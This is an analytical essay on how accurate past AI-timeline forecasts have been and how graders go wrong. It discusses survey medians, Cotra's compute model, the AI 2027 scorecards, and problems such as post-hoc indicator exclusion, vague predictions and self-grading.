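Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The researchers' median would give a pace multiplier of about 17, which shows why the method needs a path that is roughly right. Dividing the researchers' other dates by 17 would be a mistake, because the result shows that they misunderstood what this task required, and their dates for very different kinds of work may not share that error.

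AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a list of famous predictions, gives the opposite impression. By August 2026, it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and counted only one as true, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, while Todd mostly examined panels' answers.

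The scoring method also matters. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months, a multiplier of between a third and one. The Ledger records a six-month prediction that comes true in month 12 as a failure, but the late result is still useful to someone planning for AGI.

### Does near-term accuracy carry over to distant dates?

There is little evidence that people who forecast the past two years well deserve more trust about 2040. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the resolved questions from its 2022 tournament. It found that AI specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate in the short run, even though they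 disagreed widely about the long-run danger of AI.

Epoch AI suggests that people can expect AGI late either because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly or because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades and disagrees with Lifland largely about what benchmarks mean. Someone with Erdil's view can predict every score correctly and still expect AGI decades later than Lifland does.

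Ajeya Cotra's record shows that a forecaster can have one of these two kinds of accuracy without the other. She came third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters. Her much older model of AGI dates, which estimated the computing power needed by comparison with biology, centred on the 2050s, and she later moved her own forecast to about 2040. In a review quoted in the discussion of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, Scott Alexander found that she had been close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

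Improvement of 30% a year compounds to 2.2 times after three years, and 200% a year compounds to 27 times. Cotra had based the lower rate mainly on a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, while progress on the most advanced systems was much faster. She had said the rate of improvement was her least certain input.

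A forecaster who checked her model against spending and chip prices would have found it very accurate, but checking it against algorithmic progress would have shown that its date was much too late. A successful near-term prediction is therefore evidence about a distant date only to the extent that it tests an assumption behind that date.

AI could soon make these forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much this skill declines on other kinds. Alexander starts with conditional forecasts, the kind needed to decide how much a result in 2027 should change a forecast of AGI in 2040.

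### How grading goes wrong

The easiest error to detect is a threshold that changes after the result, because the score changes while the data stay the same. For example, the score for time horizons went from 0.66 to 1.04 when graded against a different version of the forecast. Such a change can be justified if the first version contained a mistake, as the first graph did here. But readers need both scores, since forecasters have more reason to look for errors in a version of their forecast that is doing badly.

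Vague wording allows almost any verdict. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and its authors counted this as correct because companies were releasing models more often. A reader who had imagined daily or weekly retraining gave it a B or B minus. The scenario also predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. One copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the measured gap as four months and another gives it as seven, and both call the prediction "basically right". A gap of four months might deserve that verdict, but nobody had written down how large an error would make the prediction wrong.

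Graders also have to choose how to read a prediction. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* grades the predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Read narrowly, one of them was that a few companies would continue to own the most advanced AI, and they do. The grader used a broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on it, and acknowledged that the narrow one would have produced a better grade. A verdict is vague, and only an opinion, if the grader can't say what result would have reversed it.

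People can also choose indicators based on their results, often with good arguments. After public salience was the biggest miss in the August grading, one of the authors passed on a suggestion to leave it out. AI does not improve faster because more people have heard of it, so the measure is irrelevant to dates, and leaving it out would raise the estimated pace. The argument is correct, but the authors had included the measure before they knew the result. They also wondered whether they should have chosen another survey, since AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader answered that the authors mostly hear from people who already care about AI, and that the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. The author who replied largely agreed.

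This error shows when people find reasons to exclude only the indicators that did badly. A fair grader would apply the same reasons to every indicator, including those that did well, and report the average with and without the excluded ones. For dates, it is best to sort the indicators in advance into those that bear on timing and those that test other parts of the scenario.

Some indicators are partly under the control of the companies they measure. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models in four areas, so forecasters had to predict OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities. OpenAI raised three of the ratings. It removed the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that question never resolved. The median forecasts for the other three were 60%, 30% and 65%. By the usual squared-error score, these were slightly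 worse overall than answering 50% each time.

Companies can make their reported scores misleadingly high or low. Some respondents gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because companies train models specifically to do well on it. Others expected companies to hide good results on Cybench because skill at hacking might attract regulators, which partly explains why the Cybench forecasts were too low. An outside test that companies have never seen can reveal training aimed at a benchmark, because scores will be much lower on the outside test. Hidden results are harder to detect, so a forecasting question should name an outside organisation that will run the test if the company publishes nothing.

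The AI Futures Project and Todd both graded their own work, so both had an obvious reason to be lenient. The project was harsh in some places, using the average that gave 65% when others gave 75% and 84%, and keeping the 17% score for research speedup. It was more lenient with its descriptions of events. For example, it judged the scenario's warning about biological weapons to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their risk ratings. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, which is much weaker than finding that a model can help build a weapon.

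A prediction left out of the grading is harder to notice than one graded too generously. The scenario seemed to have companies using their best models privately for months before release, but by early 2026 the public appeared to get new models within weeks. The February grading did not mention this. When a reader brought it up, one of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten. An outsider could prevent such omissions by listing every prediction before any resolve. Two graders could then judge the full list separately. If they disagree on a third of the verdicts, the difference between a score of 65% and one of 75% means very little.
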